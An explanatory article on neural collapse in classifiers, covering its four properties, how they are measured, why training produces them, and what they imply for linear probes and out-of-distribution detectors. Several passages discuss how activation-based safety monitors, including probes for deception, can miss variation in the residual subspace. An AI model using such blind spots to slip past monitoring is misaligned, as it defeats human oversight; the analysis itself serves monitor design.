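# Neural collapse and what it implies for probing, anomaly detection and safety monitoring

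## What is neural collapse, and how is it measured?

Neural collapse is a geometric pattern that forms in neural networks trained to classify inputs. Late in training, the network's internal vectors for examples of the same class draw together around a single point. The points for different classes spread out as evenly as possible, and the final layer's weights line up with them. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) named the pattern and documented it in image classifiers.

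Neural collapse matters to people who work on AI safety because several of their tools use the internal vectors it affects. They train small classifiers to detect properties such as deception from these vectors, and they build detectors that compare a new input's vector with vectors from training. If training squeezes a whole class to a point, the vectors may contain less information for these tools to use. It is not obvious in advance whether unusual inputs then become easier or harder to detect. Neural collapse is unrelated to "model collapse", the degradation of generative models that train repeatedly on machine-generated data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) treats the two as fundamentally different concepts.

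### A feature map and a linear layer

A classifier with C classes has two parts. All the layers but the last turn an input x into a list of p numbers, its feature vector h(x). The last layer is linear. It holds a weight vector w_c and a bias b_c for each class, and computes the scores

⟨w_c, h⟩ + b_c for c = 1, …, C,

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product. The network's answer is the class with the highest score. Stacking the weight vectors as the rows of a matrix W gives the compact form Wh + b.

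Training adjusts the parameters of both parts to lower a loss, usually cross-entropy. The scores are turned into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum, and cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, averaged over the training set. Training error is a cruder measure, the share of training examples that the network misclassifies. An example counts as correct once its own class has the top score, however small the margin, but its loss keeps falling as the margin grows and never quite reaches zero.

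The loss therefore keeps falling after the training error reaches zero. Papyan, Han and Donoho call this period the terminal phase of training. In practice they counted it as starting at 99.9% training accuracy (99.6% for ImageNet, a large photograph collection), because several standard datasets contain mislabelled images that can make a perfect score impossible. Although the error can barely improve after this point, the features and weights keep changing, and collapse continues well into this phase.

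### The four properties

Write μ_c for the average feature vector of class c over the training set and μ_G for the average over all classes, and suppose that every class has the same number of examples. The deviation of any feature vector from the overall average splits into two pieces:

h − μ_G = (h − μ_c) + (μ_c − μ_G).

A covariance matrix is the average of such deviations multiplied by their own transposes. When one averages the products of the two pieces, the cross terms vanish, because the deviations within each class average to zero. What remains is

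Σ_T = Σ_W + Σ_B.

The total covariance is the within-class covariance (how features scatter around their own class mean) plus the between-class covariance (how the class means scatter around the overall mean). The C centred means μ_c − μ_G add up to zero, so they span at most C − 1 dimensions. Their span is the class-mean subspace, and everything orthogonal to it is the residual subspace. The residual subspace is usually much larger. With 512 features and ten classes, it has at least 503 dimensions, while the class-mean subspace has at most nine.

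Neural collapse consists of four statements about these quantities as training goes on.

NC1, variability collapse: Σ_W → 0. Every training example's features converge to the mean of its class.

NC2 is convergence to a simplex ETF, in which the centred means approach equal length and the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches −1/(C − 1).

NC3, or self-duality, means that the weight vectors become proportional to the centred means. In symbols, Wᵀ/‖W‖_F − M/‖M‖_F → 0, where the columns of M are the centred means and ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

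NC4, nearest class mean: the class with the highest score becomes the class whose mean lies closest to h in ordinary distance.

The name in NC2 is short for simplex equiangular tight frame. For two classes it is a pair of opposite vectors, for three an equilateral triangle seen from its centre, for four a regular tetrahedron. No equal spread can be wider. If C vectors of length one all have the same pairwise cosine t, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)t, and since a squared length cannot be negative, t is at least −1/(C − 1). With ten classes the angle comes to about 96 degrees, and with a thousand it is barely more than a right angle. The standard version is the set of columns of

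E = √(C/(C − 1)) · (I − J/C),

where I is the identity matrix and J the C-by-C matrix of ones. Papyan and colleagues count any rescaled or rotated copy as well, including copies placed inside a feature space with more dimensions than C.

NC4 follows from the properties before it by a short calculation. Expanding the squared distance gives

‖h − μ_c‖² = ‖h − μ_G‖² − 2⟨h − μ_G, μ_c − μ_G⟩ + ‖μ_c − μ_G‖².

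The first term is the same for every class, and the last term is too under NC2. The nearest mean is therefore the one with the largest inner product in the middle term. Under NC3, that inner product equals the network's score up to scale, provided the biases cancel the contribution of μ_G.

### Three classes in three dimensions

A small case makes the geometry concrete. Take three classes and three features, and let the class means be

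μ_1 = (1, 0, 0), μ_2 = (−1/2, √3/2, 0), μ_3 = (−1/2, −√3/2, 0).

The three class means sum to zero, so the overall mean is the origin and no centring is needed. Each has length one, since 1/4 + 3/4 = 1 for the second and third. Every pair has inner product −1/2, which for μ_2 and μ_3 comes from 1/4 − 3/4. This equals −1/(C − 1) for C = 3, so NC2 holds exactly. The columns of E for C = 3 form the same triangle in a different orientation, and the first is roughly (0.82, −0.41, −0.41).

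If the final layer satisfies NC3, with w_c = μ_c and all biases zero, an input with features h = (0.6, 0.3, 5) has scores of 0.60, −0.04 and −0.56 for classes 1, 2 and 3, so the network picks class 1. The squared distances from h to the three class means are 25.25, 26.53 and 27.57, so class 1 also has the nearest mean, as NC4 requires.

The third coordinate did not affect either decision, because it adds nothing to any score and adds the same 25 to every squared distance. All three class means lie in the plane of the first two axes, which is the class-mean subspace, and the third axis is the residual subspace. An input can lie five units along that axis, five times the length of any class mean, without changing the scores.

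### Measures of collapse

No finite training run reaches these limits, so researchers need numbers that say how near a network has come. For NC1, Papyan and colleagues used

Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C.

The trace Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The dagger marks the pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix on the directions where it is nonzero and returns zero on the rest. If we treat scatter within classes as noise and separation between classes as signal, the measure is an inverse signal-to-noise ratio. It falls towards zero as features gather at their class means.

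Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse*, preferred a simpler ratio, Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_B), partly because it is easier to analyse and its numerator is zero only when Σ_W is zero. The same ratio is the main measure in *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026).

A third option works on pairs of classes. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, defined the class-distance normalised variance (CDNV) of classes i and j as

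(Var_i + Var_j) / (2‖μ_i − μ_j‖²),

where Var_i is the mean squared distance of class i's features from their own mean. One averages it over all pairs. It requires no large matrix to be inverted, and its cost grows only in proportion to the number of features, which is why *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse* (2022) recommends it as a stand-in when that number is large. The power of the distance matters here. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, had earlier used a variant with the fourth power in the denominator, which makes the result depend on the units of the features. It showed a 145-fold improvement from small to large language models, and a factor of 64 in that figure came merely from the larger models' longer vectors.

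Papyan and colleagues checked NC2 in two parts. To check for equal lengths, they divided the standard deviation of the centred means' lengths by the average length. To check for equal angles, they computed the standard deviation of the cosines between all pairs of centred means, and the average absolute difference between each cosine and −1/(C − 1). They ran the same checks on the weight vectors. For NC3, they used the squared distance between the two normalised matrices in the definition above, whereas *Neural Collapse Dynamics* uses one minus the average cosine between each weight vector and its class mean.

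Another NC3 measure, used by Kothapalli (2022) in the review *Neural Collapse*, multiplies the weights by the class means and compares the product with the pattern an ETF would give. But the product matches that pattern whenever the weights are the pseudoinverse of the matrix of means, even if the means do not form an ETF and the weights are not proportional to them. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, therefore measure the means, the weights and the match between them separately.

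NC4 has the most direct measure, the share of inputs on which the network and the nearest-mean rule disagree, but it is the weakest evidence of collapse. Zhao and colleagues found that NC4 held whenever training accuracy was close to 100%, whether or not the other three properties did, and dropped it from their main analysis. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) also omits it, because it is a behavioural consequence rather than a measure of geometry.

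There is no agreed threshold for how small a value must be to count as collapse. Tirer and colleagues observe that in practice the measures stop falling above zero, at a level that varies with the dataset, architecture and training settings. The measures also have different scales. When Zhao and colleagues trained a small image network on pictures of clothing by ordinary stochastic gradient descent, their measures of NC1, NC2 and NC3 ended at 0.05, 0.29 and 0.35, reductions of 99%, 63% and 75% from the values before training. They therefore judge the strength of collapse relative to an untrained network and to the lowest values seen in any run.

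The properties also need not appear together. Among the best runs of four optimisers (the rules that turn gradients into weight updates), the AdamW run had the lowest NC2 value, 0.14, and tied for the lowest NC1 value, 0.01. But its NC3 value was 0.49, compared with 0.10 to 0.17 for the others. A claim based on one measure that a network "shows neural collapse" may therefore be true of the features but not of the weights.

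Exact collapse, with Σ_W equal to zero, is a mathematical limit. Experimenters usually report approximate collapse on the training data, since the means and covariances above are computed from training examples. Features of new photographs from the same classes could still be scattered, even if every one of these measures shows collapse.

### Variance outside the class-mean subspace

The most common measure of NC1, Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†), leaves out any variance Σ_W contains in the residual subspace, because Σ_B is zero there and so is its pseudoinverse.

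The three-class example shows how much within-class variation the measure can leave out. Σ_B is diagonal with entries 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and its pseudoinverse has entries 2, 2 and 0. Suppose the features of every class scatter around their mean with variance 0.01 along each of the first two axes and r along the third. The table compares r = 0 with r = 4, where a typical deviation along the third axis is twice the length of a class mean.

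| Measure | r = 0 | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_B) | 0.02 | 4.02 |
| CDNV | 0.007 | 1.34 |

By the first measure the two networks are equally collapsed. By the other two, the second network has hardly collapsed at all.

Real networks behave like this. In *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks*, Xu and Liu (2023) trained a ResNet50, a standard image network, on ImageNet. The within-class variance inside the class-mean subspace fell steadily during training, while the within-class variance in the residual subspace kept growing. In a smaller ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the pseudoinverse measure declined, but the plain ratio of squared distances, which counts all directions, showed no consistent trend.

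Their explanation is that the ordinary loss does not prevent the growth. Adding any amount of scatter at right angles to all the weight vectors leaves the scores, and hence the loss, unchanged. A penalty on the size of the features would remove this freedom, but standard training penalises only the parameters. Σ_W may therefore not tend to 0, even in a network that looks thoroughly collapsed by the usual measure. The freedom disappears when a network has fewer features than classes, as in the small vision transformers that Xu and Liu also tested (192 and 384 features for 1,000 classes), because the class means can then span the whole feature space.

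Whether the blind spot is a fault depends on the purpose. Xu and Liu wanted a measure that indicates how well a pretrained network's features will serve a linear classifier on new tasks. An invertible linear transformation of the features makes no difference to such a classifier, which can undo it, and they argue that the measure should not change under one either. The pseudoinverse measure fails this test. With Σ_B = diag(1, 0) and Σ_W the identity, adding the second feature to the first doubles Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) from 1 to 2. It is also numerically delicate. The 999th eigenvalue of Σ_B in their ResNet50 was about 0.002, and inverting it multiplies any noise in that direction by 500. They propose the Variability Collapse Index,

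VCI = 1 − Tr(Σ_T† Σ_B)/rank(Σ_B),

which passes the test and which determines the lowest squared error that a linear classifier can reach on the features. In the table it would read 0.02 in both columns. So the repaired measure is just as silent about independent variance along the third axis, which makes no difference to how well a linear classifier can separate the three classes.

Unfamiliar inputs or hidden information, however, may show up in the residual subspace. Work on unfamiliar inputs still tends to report the pseudoinverse measure. Both the detection method *NECO* (2023) and *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection* use it. A low value is good evidence that classes are tight inside the class-mean subspace, but it doesn't tell us anything about the residual subspace.

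### Why the average cosine proves nothing

The other trap concerns NC2. It is tempting to compute the cosines between all pairs of centred class means, average them, find a number close to −1/(C − 1), and conclude that training has built a simplex ETF. Abrahao points out that the average could hardly have been anything else. Write m_c for the centred means. They sum to zero, so

0 = ‖Σ_c m_c‖² = Σ_c ‖m_c‖² + Σ_{c≠c′} ⟨m_c, m_c′⟩.

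If they all have length r, this becomes 0 = Cr² + r² × (the sum of C(C − 1) cosines), so the average cosine is exactly −1/(C − 1).

Any four vectors of equal length that sum to zero have an average pairwise cosine of −1/3, whether or not they come from a trained network. For example, four equal-length vectors pointing east, west, north and south lie in a plane, but they have the same average cosine as a tetrahedron. Two of their six pairs have cosine −1 and the other four have cosine 0. The standard deviation of the six cosines distinguishes the two arrangements, because it is 0.47 for the vectors in a plane and zero for a tetrahedron.

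Abrahao made this mistake in an earlier version of the work, which treated an average cosine of about −0.10 among ten categories of words in language models as a sign of an emerging ETF, because the ideal is −0.111. Random groupings of the same vectors scored as well or better. The identity for the plain average holds only approximately when classes differ in size and the vectors are centred at the weighted mean, but this does not make the average usable as evidence.

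The objection does not apply to the 2020 results. Papyan and colleagues plotted the standard deviation of the cosines, and when they compared the cosines with −1/(C − 1), they averaged the absolute gaps across pairs, so gaps in opposite directions could not cancel. Either measure is zero only if every pair has the same angle.

Even the spread is uninformative when there are very few classes. Two centred means of equally large classes are always exact opposites, and three centred means of equal length always form the triangle in the worked example. NC2 therefore holds automatically for a yes-or-no distinction, and only the other properties can be used to distinguish a collapsed network from an ordinary one.

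### Probes, unfamiliar inputs and two scores

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the activations of a frozen network to test whether they encode some property. The property can be one the network did not learn to classify, such as whether a photograph shown to an animal classifier was taken indoors. High accuracy on held-out examples means that the activations encode the property linearly, but it does not show that the network uses it.

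Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data, such as an X-ray submitted to that animal classifier. A detector computes a score for each input, and its user sets a threshold. The geometry of the features affects which scores work. In the three-class example, an input with features (1, 0, 5) gets exactly the same class scores as an input at μ_1, so a detector that uses only the class scores cannot separate the two, while one that measures distance along the third axis can do so easily.

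Two numbers summarise how well such a detector performs. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the detector ranks a random positive case (here an OOD input) above a random negative one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. FPR95 measures performance at a single threshold, the one at which the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs as familiar. It is the share of OOD inputs that the detector also accepts at that threshold, so lower is better. If the detector accepts 200 out of 1,000 OOD inputs, FPR95 is 20%.

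A high AUROC shows that two sets of inputs receive different scores, but not why. Abrahao built a detector for unfamiliar documents using distances between language-model features and category centres, and it reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.97. But only about 500 frequent tokens (words or pieces of words) had a distance to look up. Every other token received a fallback value, and the unfamiliar documents contained more of these tokens. When Abrahao scored only the tokens with real distances, the AUROC fell to between 0.36 and 0.45, below the 0.5 expected by chance.

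## Why does training produce this geometry?

The cross-entropy loss has no term for the angles between classes or the scatter within them. The standard explanation of collapse is that, when large weights and large features are both penalised, a network with the four properties reaches a low loss with the smallest penalty. A small optimisation problem makes this precise, and most of the theory is either built on that problem or meant to justify it.

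### Features as free variables

A real network's features depend on its inputs through a great many shared parameters. The unconstrained features model, which Dustin Mixon and two colleagues proposed in 2020, drops that dependence. It assumes that the earlier layers can send each training example anywhere, and so treats the feature vectors themselves as variables. With C classes of n examples each, N = Cn examples in all, and no biases, the problem is to minimise

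(1/N) Σ ℓ(W h_{c,i}, c) + (λ_W/2) ‖W‖_F² + (λ_H/2) Σ ‖h_{c,i}‖²

over W and every feature vector h_{c,i}. Here ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, both sums run over all examples, and the two λs set the strength of the penalties.

Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, derived a closely related problem from ordinary training with weight decay, which penalizes the squared size of all the network's parameters. They split the penalty into a part for the last layer and a part for the rest. Limiting the size of the earlier weights restricts which features the network can produce, and they replaced this complicated set of features with a simple one that limits only their average squared length. The replacement is a guess, as they acknowledge. It matters greatly, because collapse does not emerge in their model if the limit applies to any power of the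 entries other than the square.

### Why the optimum is a simplex

For any fixed W, each example of class c contributes ℓ(Wh, c)/N + (λ_H/2)‖h‖² to the total loss. This function is strictly convex in h, so it has exactly one minimiser. The function is the same for every example in the class, so all n examples must share one feature vector h_c, which is NC1.

Now consider the margins ⟨w_c − w_c′, h_c⟩, the amounts by which the correct class outscores each of the others. The loss on class c is the logarithm of 1 + Σ exp(−margin), summed over the C − 1 wrong classes. Since the exponential is convex, this sum is smallest, for a given average margin, when all the margins are equal. A second use of convexity shows that no class should have a larger average margin than another. The loss is therefore at least

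log(1 + (C − 1)e^(−m)),

where m is the average of all the margins. Collecting terms gives

m = Σ_c ⟨w_c − w̄, h_c⟩ / (C − 1),

where w̄ is the mean of the weight vectors. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, m can be no larger than the norm of W times the norm of the matrix of class features, divided by C − 1. It reaches that ceiling only if w̄ is zero and each h_c is the same positive multiple of w_c. Any other arrangement pays a larger penalty for the same average margin. This gives NC3.

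The two sets of conditions are compatible, and together they allow only one shape. If features are multiples of weights, equal margins require every pair of weight vectors to have the same inner product a. The weight vectors sum to zero, so taking the inner product of w_c with that sum gives ‖w_c‖² + (C − 1)a = 0. The weight vectors therefore all have the same length, and the cosine between any two is −1/(C − 1), which is NC2. The feature space only needs to have at least C − 1 dimensions. The penalties then fix the overall scale, and NC4 follows by the earlier calculation.

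The problem is not convex, because W and the features are multiplied together, but *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) shows that with cross-entropy and weight decay it has no suboptimal local minima where an optimiser could get stuck. Every critical point other than a global minimum is a strict saddle, a point from which the objective curves downwards in some direction.

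The argument relies on equal class sizes. Fang and colleagues predicted that with unequal classes, the weight vectors of the small classes would move closer together and, past a finite ratio of class sizes, merge into one. The network would then give all the small classes the same probability as each other, whatever the input. They then found this "minority collapse" in two standard architectures trained on clothing images and on CIFAR-10. In the case they plotted, it occurred close to the predicted ratio. This is the best evidence that such a crude model captures something about real training, because nobody had reported the effect before they predicted it.

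### The two-class case

With two classes, one example in each and both penalties set to λ, the optimum has w_2 = −w_1 and h_2 = −h_1, with the features pointing along the weights. If the weights have length a and the features length b, each margin is 2ab and the objective is

log(1 + e^(−2ab)) + λ(a² + b²).

For a given product ab, the penalty is smallest when a = b. The margin is then m = 2a², and the loss including the penalty is log(1 + e^(−m)) + λm, which is smallest at m = log(1/λ − 1). With λ = 0.01, the margin is about 4.6, all four vectors have length 1.52, and the correct class gets a probability of 99%. With λ = 0.001, the margin is 6.9 and the probability is 99.9%. If λ is a half or more, the penalty outweighs any gain from a larger margin, and every vector shrinks to zero.

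If one feature vector also had a component of length 0.5 at right angles to the weights, the margins would not change, but the penalty would rise by 0.125λ. The optimum therefore has no such component. Unlike this model, ordinary training allows such scatter to grow, as it did in Xu and Liu's ResNet50.

### From collapsed features to aligned weights

Papyan and colleagues gave a different argument in 2020. They took NC1 and NC2 as given and asked what the best last layer would then be. Their starting point was a formula that Webb and Lowe derived in 1990 for the linear classifier with the lowest squared error on fixed features, where the target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others:

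W = (1/C) Mᵀ Σ_T†, b = (1/C)·1 − W μ_G.

As before, M holds the centred class means in its columns. Under NC1 the within-class covariance is zero, so Σ_T equals Σ_B, which is MMᵀ/C. Substituting gives

W = Mᵀ(MMᵀ)† = M†.

Under NC2, M has C − 1 equal nonzero singular values, and the pseudoinverse of such a matrix is a multiple of its transpose. So W = αMᵀ for some positive α, which is NC3. The bias cancels the contribution of μ_G, so the score of class c is α⟨μ_c − μ_G, h − μ_G⟩ + 1/C, and NC4 follows as before.

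In the three-class example from the previous section, MMᵀ is diag(3/2, 3/2, 0), so α is 2/3. An input at μ_1 scores 2/3 + 1/3 = 1 for its own class and −1/3 + 1/3 = 0 for each of the others, which are the target values.

A companion theorem covers cross-entropy. On fixed, linearly separable features, gradient descent tends toward the classifier with the largest margin for the size of its weights. When the class means form a simplex ETF, that classifier's weights are proportional to the means. Both theorems concern a last layer that has reached a particular optimum. They do not cover AdamW, so Zhao and colleagues' AdamW run, which produced tight features but poorly aligned weights, does not contradict them. The theorems also do not explain why NC1 and NC2 arise.

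### Weight decay and long training

Papyan and colleagues trained for 350 passes through the data with a weight decay of 0.0005, except on ImageNet, where they used 300 passes and 0.0001. Both choices have a counterpart in the theory. Without weight decay, cross-entropy has no minimum at finite parameter values, and in the two-class formula m grows without limit as λ goes to zero. Many arrangements then drive the loss towards zero, so the outcome depends on the path training takes.

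In the one-layer model, training can lead to collapse without any penalty. *Diagonalizing the Softmax* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2025) removes both penalties and studies gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Earlier work had shown that the parameters approach, in direction, a stationary point of a margin problem whose global optimum is collapse, but had left open whether training might end at a saddle instead. The paper proves that gradient flow reaches collapse when the number of classes is a power of two and the starting weights are built from Hadamard matrices, whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose rows are orthogonal. With eight or more classes, some of these runs first move away from collapse, at least by the natural measures of distance.

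The proof also helps explain why collapse requires long training. The gradient of cross-entropy is proportional to the probability still on the wrong classes, which falls exponentially as margins grow. In the two-class case, the gradient shrinks by a factor of ten as the margin grows from 4.6 to 6.9. The arrangement of the classes therefore changes more and more slowly in the terminal phase. A run with an unlucky initialization can also stay near a saddle point for an arbitrarily long time.

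### A proof for wide networks

In *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse*, Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues (2024) objected that the unconstrained model ignores the data. They proved collapse for a network with actual inputs and gradient descent on all its layers. The proof assumes squared loss, weight decay, small enough steps and suitably scaled starting weights. The network must end in at least two linear layers with no activation function between them. Its first layer must have at least as many units as there are training examples (50,000 for CIFAR-10), and no later layer may be wider than the one before it. The activation function must be smooth, with a slope that never reaches zero. This excludes the common ReLU, which sets negative values to zero.

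Training then has two phases. In the first, the network fits the labels, which takes time that grows only logarithmically with 1/λ. In the second, which takes time proportional to 1/λ, weight decay balances the linear layers, bringing W_{k+1}ᵀW_{k+1} close to W_kW_kᵀ for each consecutive pair. When the last two layers are balanced, the features entering the last one can lie only in directions that affect its output. This rules out the scatter at right angles to the weights that Xu and Liu described. Because the outputs also match the labels, all the examples of a class must have nearly the same features.

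This proves NC1. The other properties also require the nonzero singular values of the last weight matrix to be nearly equal. The theorem guarantees this if there are many linear layers and the solution is either close to a global optimum or stable under large learning rates. The class means then become orthogonal, and centring equal-length orthogonal vectors turns them into a simplex ETF. In experiments on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, Jacot and colleagues found that adding linear layers improved NC2 but hardly affected NC1. A standard classifier has only one final linear layer, so the proof does not apply to it.

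### Fewer dimensions can beat full collapse

Experimenters have also measured collapse in layers before the last. To model this, theorists put several weight matrices after the free features in the unconstrained model, which changes the optimum. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, used squared loss, a penalty on every matrix and ReLU between the layers. With at least four layers and six classes, or three layers and ten classes, they constructed a solution with a lower loss than full collapse. For ten classes, its intermediate class means span five dimensions instead of ten. Every optimum still has one vector per class at the last layer, so NC1 still holds, but NC2 does not.

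*The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias* (Garrod and Keating, 2024) extended the result to cross-entropy. Both teams attributed it to the penalty, because when many matrices are multiplied together, the smallest total penalty for a given product depends mainly on its rank, the number of dimensions it uses. But *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) found that depth alone is enough to make full collapse suboptimal. Without the penalties, full collapse was still not the best solution with two linear layers and six classes, or with three layers and four classes.

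When matrices are multiplied, the signal shrinks faster if it occupies more dimensions. If each matrix has a Frobenius norm of one and r equal singular values, each singular value is 1/√r, and the product of L aligned weight matrices and the feature matrix has norm r^(−L/2). Collapse has better angles between classes, but past some depth an arrangement with fewer dimensions has larger margins because its scores are so much larger.

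Three arrangements of ten classes illustrate the trade-off. The classes can form a simplex, which occupies nine dimensions. They can form five opposite pairs, each on its own axis, like the east, west, north and south vectors of the previous section with three more axes. Or they can lie in a plane as the corners of a regular decagon. The table gives the smallest margin each arrangement achieves when every matrix has norm one.

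| Weight layers after the free features | Simplex (9 dimensions) | Opposite pairs (5) | Decagon (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.100 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.037 | 0.045 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.0014 | 0.0040 | 0.0048 |

The simplex is optimal only with a single layer. In the limit of infinite depth, Garrod and colleagues proved that the regular polygon is optimal among solutions that satisfy NC1 and have equal-length features and a positive semidefinite score matrix. The polygon is a softmax code, the arrangement with the largest margins when the feature space has too few dimensions for a simplex. Depth therefore has the same effect as a narrow layer, even when every layer is wide.

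Experimenters often see deep networks collapse, even though these results seem to predict that they rarely would. Part of the reason is that training can easily reach a solution that isn't the best one. Garrod and Keating showed that, when the penalty is small, some fully collapsed solutions have no direction of downward curvature, so gradient descent can settle there. They also found that, as the network widens, the set of parameters producing collapse comes to have more dimensions than the set producing any given flatter solution. According to the 2026 work, random starting weights in a very wide network also push the scores towards a simplex from the first step.

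The settings that produce low rank in real networks are also fairly extreme. Súkeník and colleagues added five layers to a ResNet20 and trained it on CIFAR-10 with a weight decay of 0.08, compared with 0.0005 in the 2020 experiments. The class means in the third added layer still spanned eight or nine of ten dimensions. On MNIST, an easier task, they spanned five to seven with a weight decay of 0.04.

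### Residual connections

Most modern networks have residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) proved in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* that the global optima of such networks approach full collapse as the number of blocks grows.

Their one-dimensional illustration shows why. Suppose that L residual blocks must together multiply a number by e³, about 20. Each block multiplies by 1 + x, where x is its weight. A single block needs a weight of 19.1, with a squared penalty of 364. Ten blocks need 0.35 each, for a total penalty of 1.2, and a hundred need 0.03 each, for a total of 0.09. A deep enough network can therefore move every training example anywhere with almost no penalty. That leaves only the last layer's penalty, and the problem reduces to an unconstrained features model with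 features of fixed length. In a network without residual connections, by contrast, every layer needs weight on each dimension just to pass it on.

The theorem assumes balanced classes, normalised activations, cross-entropy or squared loss, and no two identical inputs with different labels. The last condition excludes language-model pretraining, where one context can have many continuations. With one linear layer per block, constant weight decay is enough, and the distance from collapse shrinks roughly as 1/√L. Transformers usually have two linear layers in this part of the block. For them, the theorem requires weight decay in all but the last layer to fade as depth grows. Under constant weight decay, there are datasets for which the optimum does not approach collapse. The theorem describes global optima and does not establish that training finds them. In experiments with 2 to 34 blocks on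 image and film-review data, the measures of collapse improved with depth.

The 2024 theorem of Súkeník and colleagues covers plain layers and their 2025 theorem covers residual ones, so the two are compatible. The 2020 data fit this reading. Garrod and colleagues point out that VGG, the only architecture in those data without skip connections, converged least well, though they offer this only as a suggestion.

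The low-rank results also seem to conflict with those of Jacot and colleagues, in which extra linear layers bring the class means closer to the ideal. The difference comes from what the last layers must output. Under squared loss, the targets for C classes span C dimensions, and a linear layer cannot restore a dimension that an earlier one has lost, so a network that fits the targets closely through a linear head must keep all C. Cross-entropy requires only that the correct class score highest, which is possible with two dimensions, and in the 2024 construction a final ReLU restores the missing dimensions.

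### No place for a new input

The unconstrained features model contains one vector for each training example but no function that turns an image into a vector. It therefore cannot predict the vector for a new photograph from a familiar class, let alone for an unfamiliar kind of image such as an X-ray. Fang and colleagues remark that the training data still enter their version through the limit on feature length, though this limit is only a single number.

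The theorems for real architectures do include inputs, but their conclusions also apply only to training examples. The 2025 theorem holds even if the labels are unrelated to the images. If someone shuffled the labels of CIFAR-10, keeping the classes equal in size, the best solution for a deep enough residual network would still be nearly collapsed. Training images of frogs and lorries that shared a shuffled label would have nearly the same features, and there would be no correct class for a new picture of a frog.

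Two networks can therefore give every training example the same features and still map an unfamiliar input to quite different places, one near a class mean and the other far out in the residual subspace. A monitor works on new inputs, so its designer has to measure where the network maps them.

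## In which image classifiers and layers does collapse appear, and does it hold on new data?

Theory predicts collapse on the training examples of idealised networks. The 2020 study was the first to measure how closely real image classifiers match this prediction.

Papyan and colleagues trained three families of image classifier. VGG is a plain stack of convolutional layers, ResNet adds residual connections, and DenseNet passes each layer the outputs of many earlier ones. They used seven datasets: MNIST, FashionMNIST (clothing), SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), STL-10 (somewhat larger photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet. They discarded images until all classes in a dataset were the same size, which left ImageNet with 600 images per class. They did not use data augmentation, the usual practice of training on randomly cropped or flipped copies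 of each image. They trained each network with 25 learning rates on each of the six smaller datasets and ten on ImageNet, for a total of 480 models. For each of the 21 pairings of network family and dataset, they reported the model with the best test accuracy in its last epoch (pass through the training data).

The measures of all four properties fell as training went on. NC1, NC2 and NC3 were measured on training images. For NC4, which was measured on test images, the network and the nearest-mean rule disagreed on fewer and fewer of them.

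That result is weaker evidence about collapse on new data than it looks, because NC4 follows whenever the class means have equal lengths and the classifier weights align with them. A network can therefore satisfy NC4 on test images that do not cluster at all.

### The claimed benefits

Papyan and colleagues argued that collapse improves accuracy on new images and resistance to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to change the network's answer. They compared test accuracy at the first epoch with zero training error to test accuracy at the last epoch. It rose in 18 of the 21 pairings of network and dataset, with a median change of 0.35 percentage points, equivalent to 35 images in CIFAR-10's test set of 10,000. The largest gain was 3.0 points, for DenseNet on STL-10. Accuracy fell in the other three pairings, by 0.6 points for DenseNet on CIFAR-100, and by 1.0 for ResNet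 and 2.7 for DenseNet on ImageNet, the largest and hardest dataset.

The way they chose the runs probably exaggerates the gain. They picked each learning rate by its test accuracy in the last epoch and then compared that epoch with an earlier one from the same run, which favours runs that happened to end well. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of collapse from that of other changes late in training, such as the scheduled cuts in the learning rate.

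To measure robustness, they took 100 test images per pairing and used the DeepFool algorithm to find the smallest change that altered the network's answer. Relative to the size of the image, this change grew by a median of 0.025 and a mean of 0.245 over the same period. The mean is about ten times the median, so a few pairings account for most of the improvement.

### Training images and new images

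If collapse explained accuracy on new images, we would expect it to appear on those images too. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, pointed out that most experiments and theorems covered only the training set, and that nobody had clearly defined collapse on new data. They studied only NC1, which they considered the weakest of the claims, and defined three versions of it. In each, the training set stays fixed while the number of training steps goes to infinity.

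- Train collapse: the features of every training example converge to a single point for its class.
- Weak test collapse: the features of a new example converge, with probability one, to one of C points, which need not be the point for its own class.
- Strong test collapse: the features of a new example converge to the point for its correct class, meaning the most probable class given the image.

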